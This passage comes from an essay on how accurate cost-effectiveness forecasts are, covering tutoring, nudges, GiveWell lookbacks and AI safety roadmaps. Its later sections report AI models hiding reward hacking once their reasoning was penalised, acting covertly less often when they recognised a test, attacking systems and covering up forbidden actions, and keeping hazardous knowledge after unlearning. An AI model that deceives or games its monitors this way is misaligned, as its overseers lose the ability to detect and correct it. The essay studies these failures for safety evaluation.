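Tutoring seems to have several of these problems at once. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, combined 265 randomised trials and found a large average benefit. Among trials of large American programmes that measured results with standardised tests, the effect was a third to a half as large. Kraft told Education Week (2025) that large programmes tend to have more pupils per tutor and provide less tutoring time. *The Scaling Dynamics and Causal Effects of a District-Operated Tutoring Program* studied one school district's programme, which gave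 6,800 pupils 125,000 hours of tutoring, or about 18 hours each. It raised reading scores by 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations and had no average effect on maths scores. The pupils got much less tutoring than in the intensive programmes Education Week describes, which take about 50 hours in a single semester. Kraft and colleagues found that programmes with a package of recommended features lost less of their effect as they grew.

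Al-Ubaydli and List advise researchers to ask why an idea might fail at scale before testing it, and to include those conditions in the first trial. When List and colleagues opened a preschool in Chicago to test a curriculum, they hired the kind of teachers who would normally apply to work in the district, because thousands of schools could not all employ exceptional ones. A similar trial of the hypothetical code monitor would run it on an AI company's everyday code, with busy staff handling the alarms. Such trials cost more at the start, and Al-Ubaydli and List worry that funders would then favour famous institutions.

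### Findings that nobody uses

An intervention that still works when repeated and scaled up produces no benefit unless someone uses it. DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, contacted the American city departments that had worked with one of the nudge units on 73 trials. By 2021, the departments had adopted a nudge from only 27% of the trials. Conditions were favourable for adoption, since the nudges were cheap and the departments had helped to test them on their own residents.

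The researchers had also asked experts to predict how often cities would adopt different kinds of nudge.

| | Experts' forecast | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge had no effect or a negative one | 11% | 25% |
| Positive effect, not significant | 23% | 25% |
| Positive and significant effect | 47% | 30% |
| Nudge was a new message | 30% | 12% |
| Nudge changed an existing message | 41% | 67% |

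The experts' forecast of the overall rate was about right, but they expected evidence to matter much more than it did. The most important factor was whether the city already sent out a letter or email that the nudge could improve. The same pattern held for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it to organisational inertia rather than the cost of sending new messages. A revised letter goes out with next year's mailing without anyone having to remember it, as they would with a new letter.

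With only 73 trials, the study could have missed a moderate influence of the evidence on adoption. Collins points out in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that the adoption rate was 17% for the third of nudges with the smallest effects and 38% for the third with the largest, though this difference was not statistically significant.

Low adoption greatly reduces the benefit of research. DellaVigna and colleagues calculate that the nudges cities adopted had a third of the impact that adopting every effective nudge would have had. The city unit's nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.7 percentage points when tested. If 27% stay in use and adoption barely depends on effectiveness, the lasting gain is about 0.5 points per nudge tested. A forecaster who expected the 8.7 points reported in journals and assumed that cities would keep every nudge would overestimate the gain by a factor of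 nearly 20.

Linos cites a review of 41 trials funded by the US Agency for International Development, fewer than a third of which led to adoption at scale. In the American cities, trials that found a significant benefit were adopted only about five percentage points more often than those that didn't. Advocates of AI safety projects may therefore overestimate the chance of adoption in the working formula if they raise it much because of a good result.

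### Are estimates without a randomised trial more optimistic?

Many cost-effectiveness claims come from observational studies, in which researchers compare people who joined a programme with people who did not, without assigning anyone at random. The comparison can mislead because the two groups may differ in ways that nobody measured. People who join are often more motivated, which might make the programme look more effective than it is.

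*How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?* (Bernard, Bryan and colleagues, 2024) compares observational and randomised estimates using data from 44 randomised trials in developing countries. In each trial, the researchers' lottery influenced who took part but didn't fully determine it. Bernard and colleagues could therefore estimate each programme's effect on the same kind of people in two ways, either by using the lottery or by ignoring it and comparing participants with similar non-participants. With the best observational method, the estimate that ignored the lottery was lower by an average of 0.047 standard deviations, a difference that chance could easily explain.

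Well-made observational estimates were thus not too optimistic on average, which is a reason not to mark down every claim that lacks a randomised trial. But individual estimates were unreliable. Their bias had a standard deviation of 0.16 across programmes, and an effect of 0.2 counts as large for many social programmes. The usual 95% confidence intervals contained the trial's estimate only 70% of the time, rather than about 95%. A larger sample does not remove this kind of error. Bernard and colleagues calculate that a randomised trial in which everyone complied would need only 148 participants to be more precise than an observational study of unlimited size.

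If the true effects of similar programmes have a standard deviation of 0.1, even a huge observational study should get a weight of only about 0.27 in the shrinkage formula. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the weight would be about 0.6.

Bernard and colleagues' finding of no average bias also depends on their method. They used automatic procedures that left little room to adjust the analysis towards a preferred answer, and they included results whether or not they were impressive. These safeguards are missing when an advocate tries several comparisons and reports the most favourable one, or when a funder sees only the studies that found a benefit.

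## How accurate have grantmakers been about their own grants?

Some funders record what they expect from a grant and later compare it with what happened. Their forecasts are more comparable to the claims made for AI safety work than railway forecasts are, because the forecaster is choosing between charitable projects. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has published its forecasting record, and GiveWell has published both a forecasting record and detailed reviews of individual grants.

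### Predicting milestones

Open Philanthropy invites staff who recommend a grant to add predictions to their write-up, each with a probability and a date. They might give a 70% chance that a charity will have staff in two more European countries by a certain day, or an 80% chance that they will want to renew the grant. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false, according to Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*

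The staff's predictions were well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the stated probabilities implied, except at the top of the scale. Events they gave a chance of more than 90% happened only slightly more than half the time. There were just eight such predictions, so presumably five came true. If each event had an independent 90% chance of happening, the chance that three or more wouldn't happen would be only about 4%. The staff were probably overconfident about their surest predictions, but eight are too few to tell by how much.

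Prieto also gives a Brier score, which measures how far predictions were from the outcomes:

> Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A prediction of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217, about the same as a well-calibrated forecaster who gave half the events a 68% chance and the other half a 32% chance.

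Open Philanthropy's staff had a fair idea of how uncertain they were, but not of which milestones their grantees would reach. Good calibration alone doesn't produce a good score. About half of the predicted events happened, so answering 50% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated but no use for telling one grant from another. Resolution measures how well forecasts separate events that will happen from events that won't. Open Philanthropy's resolution was 0.037, and the best possible was 0.25. Removing every remaining calibration error would have improved its Brier score only from 0.217 to about 0.213. Prieto points out that staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes, and that more careful work might not be worth the time.

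The most serious caveat is that the person who made a prediction usually scored it too. Staff could have unknowingly chosen events that were easy to predict or resolved ambiguous cases in their own favour. Of the 1,345 predictions that had come due, staff also had not yet scored 487 and had marked another 115 as "not assessed", often because they waited until a grant came up for renewal. Nobody knows whether the missing results would make the record look better or worse.

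Only 13% of the predictions looked four or more years ahead. These were about as accurate as the shorter-range ones, perhaps because staff avoided long-range questions that seemed too hard to predict. The results also pool every field that Open Philanthropy funded, so they don't show how well its staff predicted the results of AI safety grants. And most of the published examples concern milestones such as hiring, which a research group can meet without making a catastrophe any less likely.

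GiveWell's staff made 660 forecasts about grants between 2021 and 2023, and 198 had resolved by the time GiveWell reviewed them in *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024). Events the staff considered likely happened slightly less often than predicted, and events they considered unlikely happened slightly more often. For instance, events with an average forecast of 17% happened 25% of the time. This looks more like overconfidence than optimism, because an optimistic forecaster would overestimate the chance of unlikely successes as well as likely ones.

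Grantmakers were more clearly optimistic about how long work would take. GiveWell gave a 60% chance that its estimate for a chlorine dispenser programme would reach a certain level by April 2023, but by then it did not have enough data to update the estimate. GiveWell concluded that both its own staff and the organisations it funds often expect work to finish sooner than it does.

### GiveWell's lookbacks

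A lookback compares what a funder expected a grant to do with what the funder now thinks it did. GiveWell published its first formal lookbacks in 2025. It measures cost-effectiveness as a multiple of the value of giving the same money to poor households as cash. Before making a grant, it lowers its estimates to account for doubtful evidence, so its lookbacks test figures that have already been discounted.

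| Grant | Expected | Estimated afterwards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination incentives, Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 | 1.8 |
| Vitamin A, Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 | 0.2 |
| Chlorine dispensers, East Africa and Malawi | About 5 million users | About a third as many | 0.3 |
| Bed nets, Democratic Republic of Congo | Child deaths cut by about 25% | About the same | 1.0 |
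| Pneumonia treatment, Tanzania | 5 times the benchmark | 9 times | 1.8 |

The numbers in the third column, including the 7,900 children's lives saved, are new estimates rather than counts. GiveWell calculated them by updating its models with new information on costs, coverage and disease.

The vaccination grant paid for small cash incentives to parents in northern Nigeria who brought their children to a clinic. GiveWell had expected to pay about $40 for each child enrolled, but the cost fell to about $20, so the $17 million reached roughly twice as many children as expected. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* attributes the saving to economies of scale, the charity's efforts to cut costs and a weaker Nigerian currency, without saying how much each contributed. Part of the success was therefore luck with exchange rates. In *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a GiveWell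 webinar about its lookbacks, a programme director recalled that the estimate had been close to GiveWell's funding threshold. A slightly larger allowance for optimism could have led GiveWell to reject a grant that turned out about twice as good as predicted.

Twelve days after publishing the lookback, GiveWell found an error in its estimate of the cost of averting a death. It raised its estimate of deaths averted from about 27,000 to about 45,000 for the full $120 million it had directed to the programme. That correction, a factor of 1.7, was nearly as large as the forecasting error the lookback was meant to measure.

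### A programme that went to plan and still fell short

The vitamin A grant missed its forecast by far more, though the charity did almost exactly what it had promised. In the first two years it delivered about 11 million supplements, as expected, and spent $5.5 million, when GiveWell would have predicted about $5 million. The error came from two assumptions about Nigeria.

GiveWell had assumed that 25% of young children lacked vitamin A, but a national survey published after the grant led it to lower that figure to 14%. The supplements do less good where fewer children need them. GiveWell had also guessed that only 5% of children would get the supplements without the charity's help, but now thinks about 45% would have, mainly through clinics and regular government health weeks. According to GiveWell, new figures for deficiency and disease lowered its cost-effectiveness estimate by about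 60%, and the higher share of children who would have got supplements anyway lowered it by about another 40%. Together, these changes leave about a quarter of the original estimate and account for most of the final shortfall.

Neither assumption came from the charity or concerned how well it would perform. The 5% was a rough guess that GiveWell had applied to every country where the programme operated. The deficiency figure is still doubtful because the new survey used two measures that gave very different results.

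GiveWell then ran into the optimizer's curse when it tried to improve by estimating cost-effectiveness separately for each Nigerian state. The charity left two states soon after entering them because the estimates for those states were low. It reported that the state governments were unhappy and that coverage dropped. GiveWell now worries that some of its state-level estimates look high or low because of noisy data, and plans to check them against the views of health ministries and the charity.

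### Dispensers that few people used

In January 2022 GiveWell recommended about $65 million for chlorine dispensers beside rural water points in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi, where people can treat the water they carry home. The charity, Evidence Action, installed its new dispensers on schedule and for slightly less than planned. Its own monitoring found chlorinated water in 56% of households, compared with a forecast of 55%.

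Then a separate study in Kenya found much lower use in some of the same villages. Evidence Action arranged a follow-up survey in 69 Kenyan villages, which suggested that about 40% fewer people used the dispensers than it had believed. In its September 2025 *Lookback*, GiveWell assumed a smaller error in the other two countries, where it had no direct evidence. On that assumption, it estimated that the programme had averted about 1,900 deaths over two years instead of 2,300, a modest shortfall.

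GiveWell's *Following the Data on Dispensers for Safe Water* reports that independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi found about a third as many users as previously estimated, or roughly 2 million people instead of 5 million. Evidence Action's *Following the Evidence Even When It's Hard* puts the drop in people with detectable chlorine in their water at 70%. GiveWell decided not to renew the grant in those two countries.

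Several errors together explain the gap. Evidence Action's staff judged chlorine levels by matching a water sample to a colour wheel, which depends on the light and leaves room for optimistic readings. They also departed from the written procedure for choosing which households to visit. GiveWell describes three or four such biases that multiplied together. Four errors of 30% in the same direction would make chlorine use look almost three times as high as it was. The errors in the claim for the code monitor multiplied in much the same way.

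GiveWell had suspected that the charity's monitoring might overstate the number of users and had already lowered the figure by 10%, but it would have needed to lower it by about two thirds. Its reviewers aren't certain why so few people used the chlorine, but they suspect that a programme is hard to sustain when people have to turn a valve every time they fetch water.

### Two grants that did about as well as expected

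GiveWell's estimate for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo held up well. Earlier randomised trials had measured how well nets prevent malaria, and the model allowed for nets that went missing or were never hung up. Interviewers looked for problems in five provinces and heard of nets made into rafts and of distributors who favoured people they knew. GiveWell judged that these problems were about as common as it had assumed.

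GiveWell also checked deaths directly. Net campaigns reach Congo's provinces at different times, so its researchers could compare children born just after a campaign with those born just before one. They found that the campaigns cut the risk of death by around a quarter, according to GiveWell's *Behind the Analysis*. This is better evidence than a revised model, since an error in the model could not have produced it, but it still depends on the provinces not differing in other ways that affected survival. The result helped persuade GiveWell to make its largest grant ever, $276 million for more nets in Congo. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* announced the grant in August 2026 and said the full analysis would follow. At the time, GiveWell was reviewing an independent researcher's attempt to replicate the analysis.

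The pneumonia grants in Tanzania are harder to judge. Between 2016 and 2022 GiveWell spent about $13 million to help the government keep clinics supplied with amoxicillin, an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. The share of clinics with the drug in stock rose from 48% in 2017 to 90% in 2022. But the government wanted more amoxicillin and might have bought it without help.

To estimate what would have happened without the grants, GiveWell looked at medicines they did not target, but the result depends on which medicine is used. Between May 2020 and March 2022, the share of clinics stocking amoxicillin, which the grants targeted, rose from 80% to 90%. The share stocking a diarrhoea treatment fell from 69% to 59%, which makes the grants look effective, but the share stocking iron and folic acid tablets rose from 76% to 90%, more than amoxicillin. In its *Lookback* (2025), GiveWell admits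 that it should have chosen the comparison in advance. Its best estimate is that the grants were nine times as cost-effective as the benchmark, against a forecast of five, but the middle half of its range runs from two to 13, so "about as expected" mostly means that the evidence could not rule out the forecast.

### When a review cannot find the error

GiveWell classes the Tanzanian grants as technical assistance, in which a charity helps a government run its own health programmes. GiveWell (2026) reviewed the first five such programmes it had supported. The figures below are multiples of the benchmark.

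| Programme | Forecast | Best estimate afterwards | Middle half of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia treatment, Tanzania | 5 | 9 | 2 to 13 |
| Malaria vaccine, three African countries | 12 | 14 | 12 to 16 |
| Syphilis testing, Liberia | 14 | 12 | 3 to 18 |
| Iron and folic acid, India | 12 | 8 | 3 to 15 |
| Deworming, India | None made | 8 | 2 to 16 |

These forecasts appear much more accurate than those for vitamin A or chlorine, but some of the agreement between forecast and result comes from reusing the original assumptions. The reviewers spent only one or two weeks on each programme. They updated its cost, the coverage it achieved and the coverage they would have expected without it, but kept their old assumptions about how common the diseases were and how well the treatments worked. Had they reviewed the vitamin A grant this way, they would have missed the larger of its two errors.

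Coverage was uncertain. Surveys that the charity commissioned in India showed full use of iron supplements rising by 34 percentage points, while government data showed a rise of 17 points. Officials in India and Tanzania praised the charities' work, though the charity's staff were present when the Indian officials spoke.

Two of the five programmes needed about $1 million more than planned, and a third needed more time. GiveWell excuses the delays caused by the COVID-19 pandemic, but not the one caused by a presidential election in Kenya, because the election date was public in advance.

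### Why five grants cannot give an average

The five ratios in the first table vary too much to give a reliable correction factor. Their simple average is 1.03, which would mean that GiveWell's estimates need no correction. Their geometric mean, which treats a doubling and a halving as cancelling out, is 0.74, which would mean cutting the estimates by about a quarter. Leaving out vitamin A raises the simple average to 1.24, and leaving out the vaccination grant lowers it to 0.83. A standard 95% confidence interval around the simple average runs from almost zero to about 2.

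A larger sample chosen the same way wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody picked these grants at random. GiveWell chose its first two because they were large or important, enough time had passed, and the findings could inform its upcoming decisions. The ratios also measure different things, including deaths, users and cost-effectiveness. A simple average gives a $65 million grant the same weight as a $7.5 million one.

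The lookbacks are better evidence about the size of errors than about their direction. Three of the five estimates were wrong by a factor of nearly two or more, in both directions and for reasons GiveWell could identify, even though the programmes were backed by randomised trials and the funder was unusually careful. A flat cut would have improved the estimates for vitamin A and chlorine but worsened the one for vaccination. The programme director who described the vaccination grant made a similar point, that someone who sees an estimate of eight times the benchmark and a threshold of ten can easily forget how uncertain the eight is.

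### What a lookback on an AI safety grant could check

A funder could review an AI safety grant in much the same way, provided it wrote down its forecast first.

Counting the AI companies that had installed the hypothetical code monitor would be like counting chlorine dispensers. The count could be exactly on target even if engineers ignored most of the alarms. The funder would need to know how often someone investigated an alarm, preferably from a person who did not work for the project. It would also need to measure how much sabotage the companies were already catching before the monitor arrived. GiveWell had no such baseline in Tanzania, where it had decided that delaying a shipment of medicine to collect one would be wrong.

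Estimates for training programmes can go wrong in the same way as the vitamin A estimate. The share of safety researchers who attended MATS shows how many people the programme reached, but not how many would have entered the field without it. If a funder assumed that 5% would have entered anyway and the true figure was 45%, it would overstate the programme's effect by a factor of 1.7. Following applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a rough comparison, and choosing that comparison before seeing the results would avoid the problem GiveWell had with its medicines.

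GiveWell could correct its figure for vitamin A deficiency because a national survey measured it. No such survey exists for the size of the risk or the share of it that the monitor removes, so a lookback would have to reuse both numbers from the original claim, as GiveWell's reviewers reused their assumptions about disease. Any optimism in those numbers would remain in the new estimate.

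## What has happened to forecasts about technical safety research?

AI companies sometimes announce what their safety research will achieve and by when. Comparing these announcements with the results gives a rough check on past forecasts, though most of the announcements state a goal without a probability. A team that sets goals with a 30% chance of success will miss about 70% of them, even if nobody on the team is too optimistic.

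| Date | Aim | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI would solve the core problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years | OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 |
| 2024 | Google DeepMind would break AI models down into parts that people can understand | The team cut back its main method in March 2025 |
| April 2025 | Anthropic would reliably detect most problems in a model by looking inside it by 2027 | Monitors are in use but are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard |
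| February 2026 | Anthropic would build an automated search for jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that matched its outside testers by January 2027 | Anthropic finished in October 2026 |

### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. OpenAI admitted that success was not guaranteed. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

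Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the promised 20%.

The team did produce research in its ten months. In work published in December 2023, it trained a strong model on the error-prone answers of a much weaker one, and the strong model often outperformed the weaker one. This result matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but it was an early step towards a goal that was supposed to take four years.

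Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share would have shrunk over time, because the promise was for 20% of OpenAI's 2023 computing power. If OpenAI's total computing power had doubled every year, the same amount would have been 2.5% of it by 2026.

The plan failed for organisational reasons before anyone could learn whether four years would have been enough. Safety research proposals usually cover whether the idea will work but include little about whether the team will stay together. If the three engineers building the hypothetical code monitor had a 20% chance of splitting up before they finished, their claimed benefit should fall by about a fifth, though the funder might recover some of the money.

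### Looking inside the models

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model as it works. Developers don't program a modern model's behaviour line by line, so they often cannot explain why it did something. Dario Amodei, who worked out the shrinkage formula for GiveWell in 2011, now runs Anthropic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he announced Anthropic's goal that interpretability would "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years, so by 2035 at the latest, it would become a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced models, much as doctors use an MRI scan.

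Amodei's essay also reports that Anthropic's researchers had found about 30 million features (patterns of internal activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept) in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so they had found perhaps 3%. In a more encouraging exercise, one group secretly gave a model a flaw and other groups tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

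Some researchers doubted that interpretability tools would ever be reliable enough. Supporters of interpretability argue that a deceptive model can easily give the right answers, but that faking its internal activity would be much harder. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, whose author once accepted this argument, objects that supporters recognise the deep flaws of behavioural tests but assume that interpretability has no equally serious flaws.

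For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to explain models completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but a complete explanation proved difficult to produce. By the end of 2026, the team was concentrating more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

The team also changed its priorities because its work became more urgent. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes down before it answers. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so this method may catch less. AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude, had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking" during these incidents.

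Some of the newer tools work well enough to use. Anthropic trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, and according to Lindsey, the company runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. That falls short of reliably detecting most problems, though Anthropic still has a year if "by 2027" means by the end of 2027. Outsiders would have trouble judging whether it had succeeded. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

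A donor in 2025 who expected interpretability research to explain completely how models work would have been disappointed, but one who hoped for a partly reliable monitor within two years would have got it. Hirschman's hiding hand principle would predict such unplanned benefits. A retrospective evaluation should credit them, but the record of construction projects suggests that a funder shouldn't count on them in advance.

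The value of the monitors also depends on how quickly the models improve. Amodei described a race between interpretability and AI capabilities, and a tool that arrives on schedule can still be too late if the models advance faster than expected. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause was for safety measures in general, so it does not show that interpretability in particular had fallen behind.

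### A method that improved on the wrong measure

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a method for separating a model's internal activity into simpler patterns. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, recalls in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that it spent the first half of the year trying to improve measures such as how accurately the patterns could reproduce the original activity. He doubts that the team learned much from this. It learned more once it started asking what the method was useful for.

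The team published its results in March 2025. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of a model's internal signals, at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request not seen in training. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress.

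According to Nanda, sparse autoencoders are still good at suggesting explanations researchers had not thought of. They do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. A June contribution to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls them a valuable tool. Only the estimates of the method's value for particular tasks therefore needed correcting, and a funder who dismissed it completely would have overcorrected.

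DeepMind had not set a date for success, so nobody can say by how much it missed. But its experience shows why a good score on an intermediate measure should raise the estimated chance that a project works only slightly. The team could have kept improving its reconstructions for years without discovering that a cheaper method worked better.

Simple probes, meanwhile, are now in use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes of a model's internal activity as one layer of the company's internal monitoring. The changes of direction at DeepMind and Anthropic are not fully independent evidence against the more ambitious approach, because the teams work on similar problems and read each other's results.

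### When the score improves more than the model

A safety technique can also seem to work better than it does because of how researchers measure it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which Google's developers were penalising a model for reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to get a high score without doing the task properly. By accident, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

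The model's use of terms related to hacking fell by 61% during training. Anyone who monitored it by searching for those terms would have thought it was behaving much better. But signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, according to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs reliably indicate the number of hacks, the figures per 100 initial hacks are as follows.

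| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks the model mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it does not mention | 11 | 46 |

The number of silent hacks quadrupled. The model's use of hacking terms fell by 61%, but the number of hacks it mentioned fell by only about 10%, presumably because it could mention a hack in fewer or vaguer words. A funder who took the 61% as the benefit could not fix the estimate with a correction factor, because the model's behaviour had got worse.

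Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could not see the model's reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. Google presented it as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning, not as a success, so it illustrates how an estimate could go wrong.

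### Models that recognise a test

AI models, like people, may behave better when they know someone is watching. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained models to avoid covert actions such as lying or secretly breaking rules. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, reports that in tests unlike those used in training, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% afterwards.

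The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

The size of the possible error depends on figures that nobody knows. If the model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and the training makes it much better at recognising tests, the hypothetical figures below would produce the published result.

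| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the model recognises | 10% | 90% |
| Covert actions when it does not recognise the test | 14.4% | 4% |
| Covert actions in all tests | 13% | 0.4% |

In this example, training appears to remove 97% of covert actions in tests but would remove only 72% in real use. The share removed, a term in the working formula, would be about 1.3 times too high. The rate of remaining covert actions would be ten times higher than the tests indicated, and that rate matters more to someone deciding whether the model is safe to use. The published figures are also consistent with no real benefit, because the training could have taught the model to recognise about 97% of tests and changed nothing else.

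Nanda describes another case, in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed 0% misaligned behaviour in the company's tests but was also much better than earlier models at detecting when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user. By subtracting the difference, they could apparently stop the model from treating prompts as tests, and so make the tests useful again.

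That was an interpretability success, though the method was very simple and did not need a complete explanation of the model. Models' ability to recognise tests is still a problem. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that models do this more often than the company believes as a limitation of its assessment.

### Dangerous knowledge that stays in the model

Developers can try to make a model less dangerous by removing what it knows about weapons or hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot left cyberattack material out of the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so leaving out the material cancelled only about a sixth of the increase.

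The same result is both a 10% fall in successes and a doubling of failures, from 9.5% to 19%. The doubling sounds far more impressive. Neither figure measures how many attacks the change would prevent, because an attacker can try again after a failure or use a different model.

Other methods, known as unlearning, try to remove knowledge after training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that other researchers had made to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If so, a low test score would overstate the protection, because someone might recover the knowledge. Moonshot's smaller reduction could be more durable, since there is less to recover from a model that never saw the material, but we can't tell from its test score alone.

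Defences against deliberate attacks have a similar problem. When researchers independently re-tested 12 published defences in 2025, most performed far worse than their developers had reported.

### Forecasts that were met or beaten

Other safety work has gone better. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme combined, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic said it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding.

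Anthropic finished work on one of its safety goals on 6 October 2026, about 12 weeks early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system, which the company compared with bug bounties it ran on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September. This is a rare example of a safety goal with a date, a stated level of confidence and a published result.

The goal was also easier to forecast than the others. It was less than a year away, Anthropic already had a technical plan, and the company could build the system without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Anthropic also judged the result itself. Finding more jailbreaks makes people safer only if someone then fixes them, so the achievement is mainly evidence that the project worked, and much weaker evidence of how much risk it removed.

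A second success came from a method that many researchers had given up on. Earlier work had suggested that individual neurons, the small units that make up a model, were too muddled to interpret, which was one reason for developing sparse autoencoders. In 2026 Shone and Dunlap found that neurons were easier to interpret than this work had assumed. Without extra training, selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could also be used to steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods could, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model.

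A January 2026 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that the company's pre-release checks could catch a model trained to sabotage Anthropic openly. This is encouraging, but a model that tried to hide its sabotage would presumably be harder to catch.

Better AI models can make safety research more productive. Nanda points out that researchers could study how models react to being tested only once the models were capable enough to notice it. Anthropic expected its search for jailbreaks to rely heavily on automation, which tends to improve with the models. A forecaster who assumed that researchers would keep working at their 2023 pace could have underestimated both what they would achieve and how hard the models would become to control.

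### What would a fair sample need?

These cases are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often safety forecasts fail. Superalignment is famous partly because it ended publicly after only ten months. A team that quietly met a modest goal would have attracted much less attention. Adding successes to the list would not solve the problem, because companies and researchers also choose which successes to publicise.

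Even a random sample of this size would provide very little information about how often such efforts succeed. Of the four efforts in the first table, only Superalignment and the search for jailbreaks have had a clear result against a dated goal, and one failed while the other succeeded. With one success in two random cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 99%. Estimating a success rate near 50% to within 15 percentage points would require about 43 cases.

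A fair sample would have to start from a list made before the results were known. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, one page of a catalogue of AI safety research programmes, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full time on reverse-engineering models, and lists their publications alongside criticisms of the approach. A reviewer could pick programmes at random from an edition of the catalogue several years old and find out what each had said it would do. Programmes that had since disappeared would stay in the sample, because the survivors are likely to be the more successful ones.

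Some programmes would have made no forecast that anyone could score. The reviewer should report how many, because leaving them out could favour short and practical projects. Anthropic's archive is useful because it preserves the original wording of a goal after the company completes or substantially changes it, but the company chooses which goals to publish. In late 2026 Cheng pointed out that its public roadmap had no goal for alignment, the problem of making models do what people intend.

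Vague aims also need a written definition of success in advance. Anthropic (2026) plans to report every year on its progress towards several aims, one of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". People could disagree about whether that had happened even with complete information. Stating probabilities would help too. If teams gave ten goals a 30% chance each and met three, their forecasts would look accurate, although a simple count would show seven failures.

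People who had not developed the safety techniques in the sample would need to measure their effects again. They would have to use tests the model was unlikely to recognise and let attackers adapt to the defence. They could then divide the new effect by the one first claimed, as researchers do when replicating studies in other fields. A funder would also need to know which techniques developers still used a year or two later.

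## Do evaluations and rules achieve what their advocates forecast?

A safety technique can start to reduce risk as soon as a developer installs it. Evaluations only produce information and rules only set requirements, so neither reduces risk until somebody else acts on them. Forecasting their effects therefore partly means forecasting how companies and governments will behave.

Suppose a group plans to test new AI models for signs that they would sabotage software. The test prevents harm only if it detects the problem, the testers report it to someone with power over the model, the report changes that person's decision, and the change comes before the harm. Suppose also that each step has a 70% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have succeeded.

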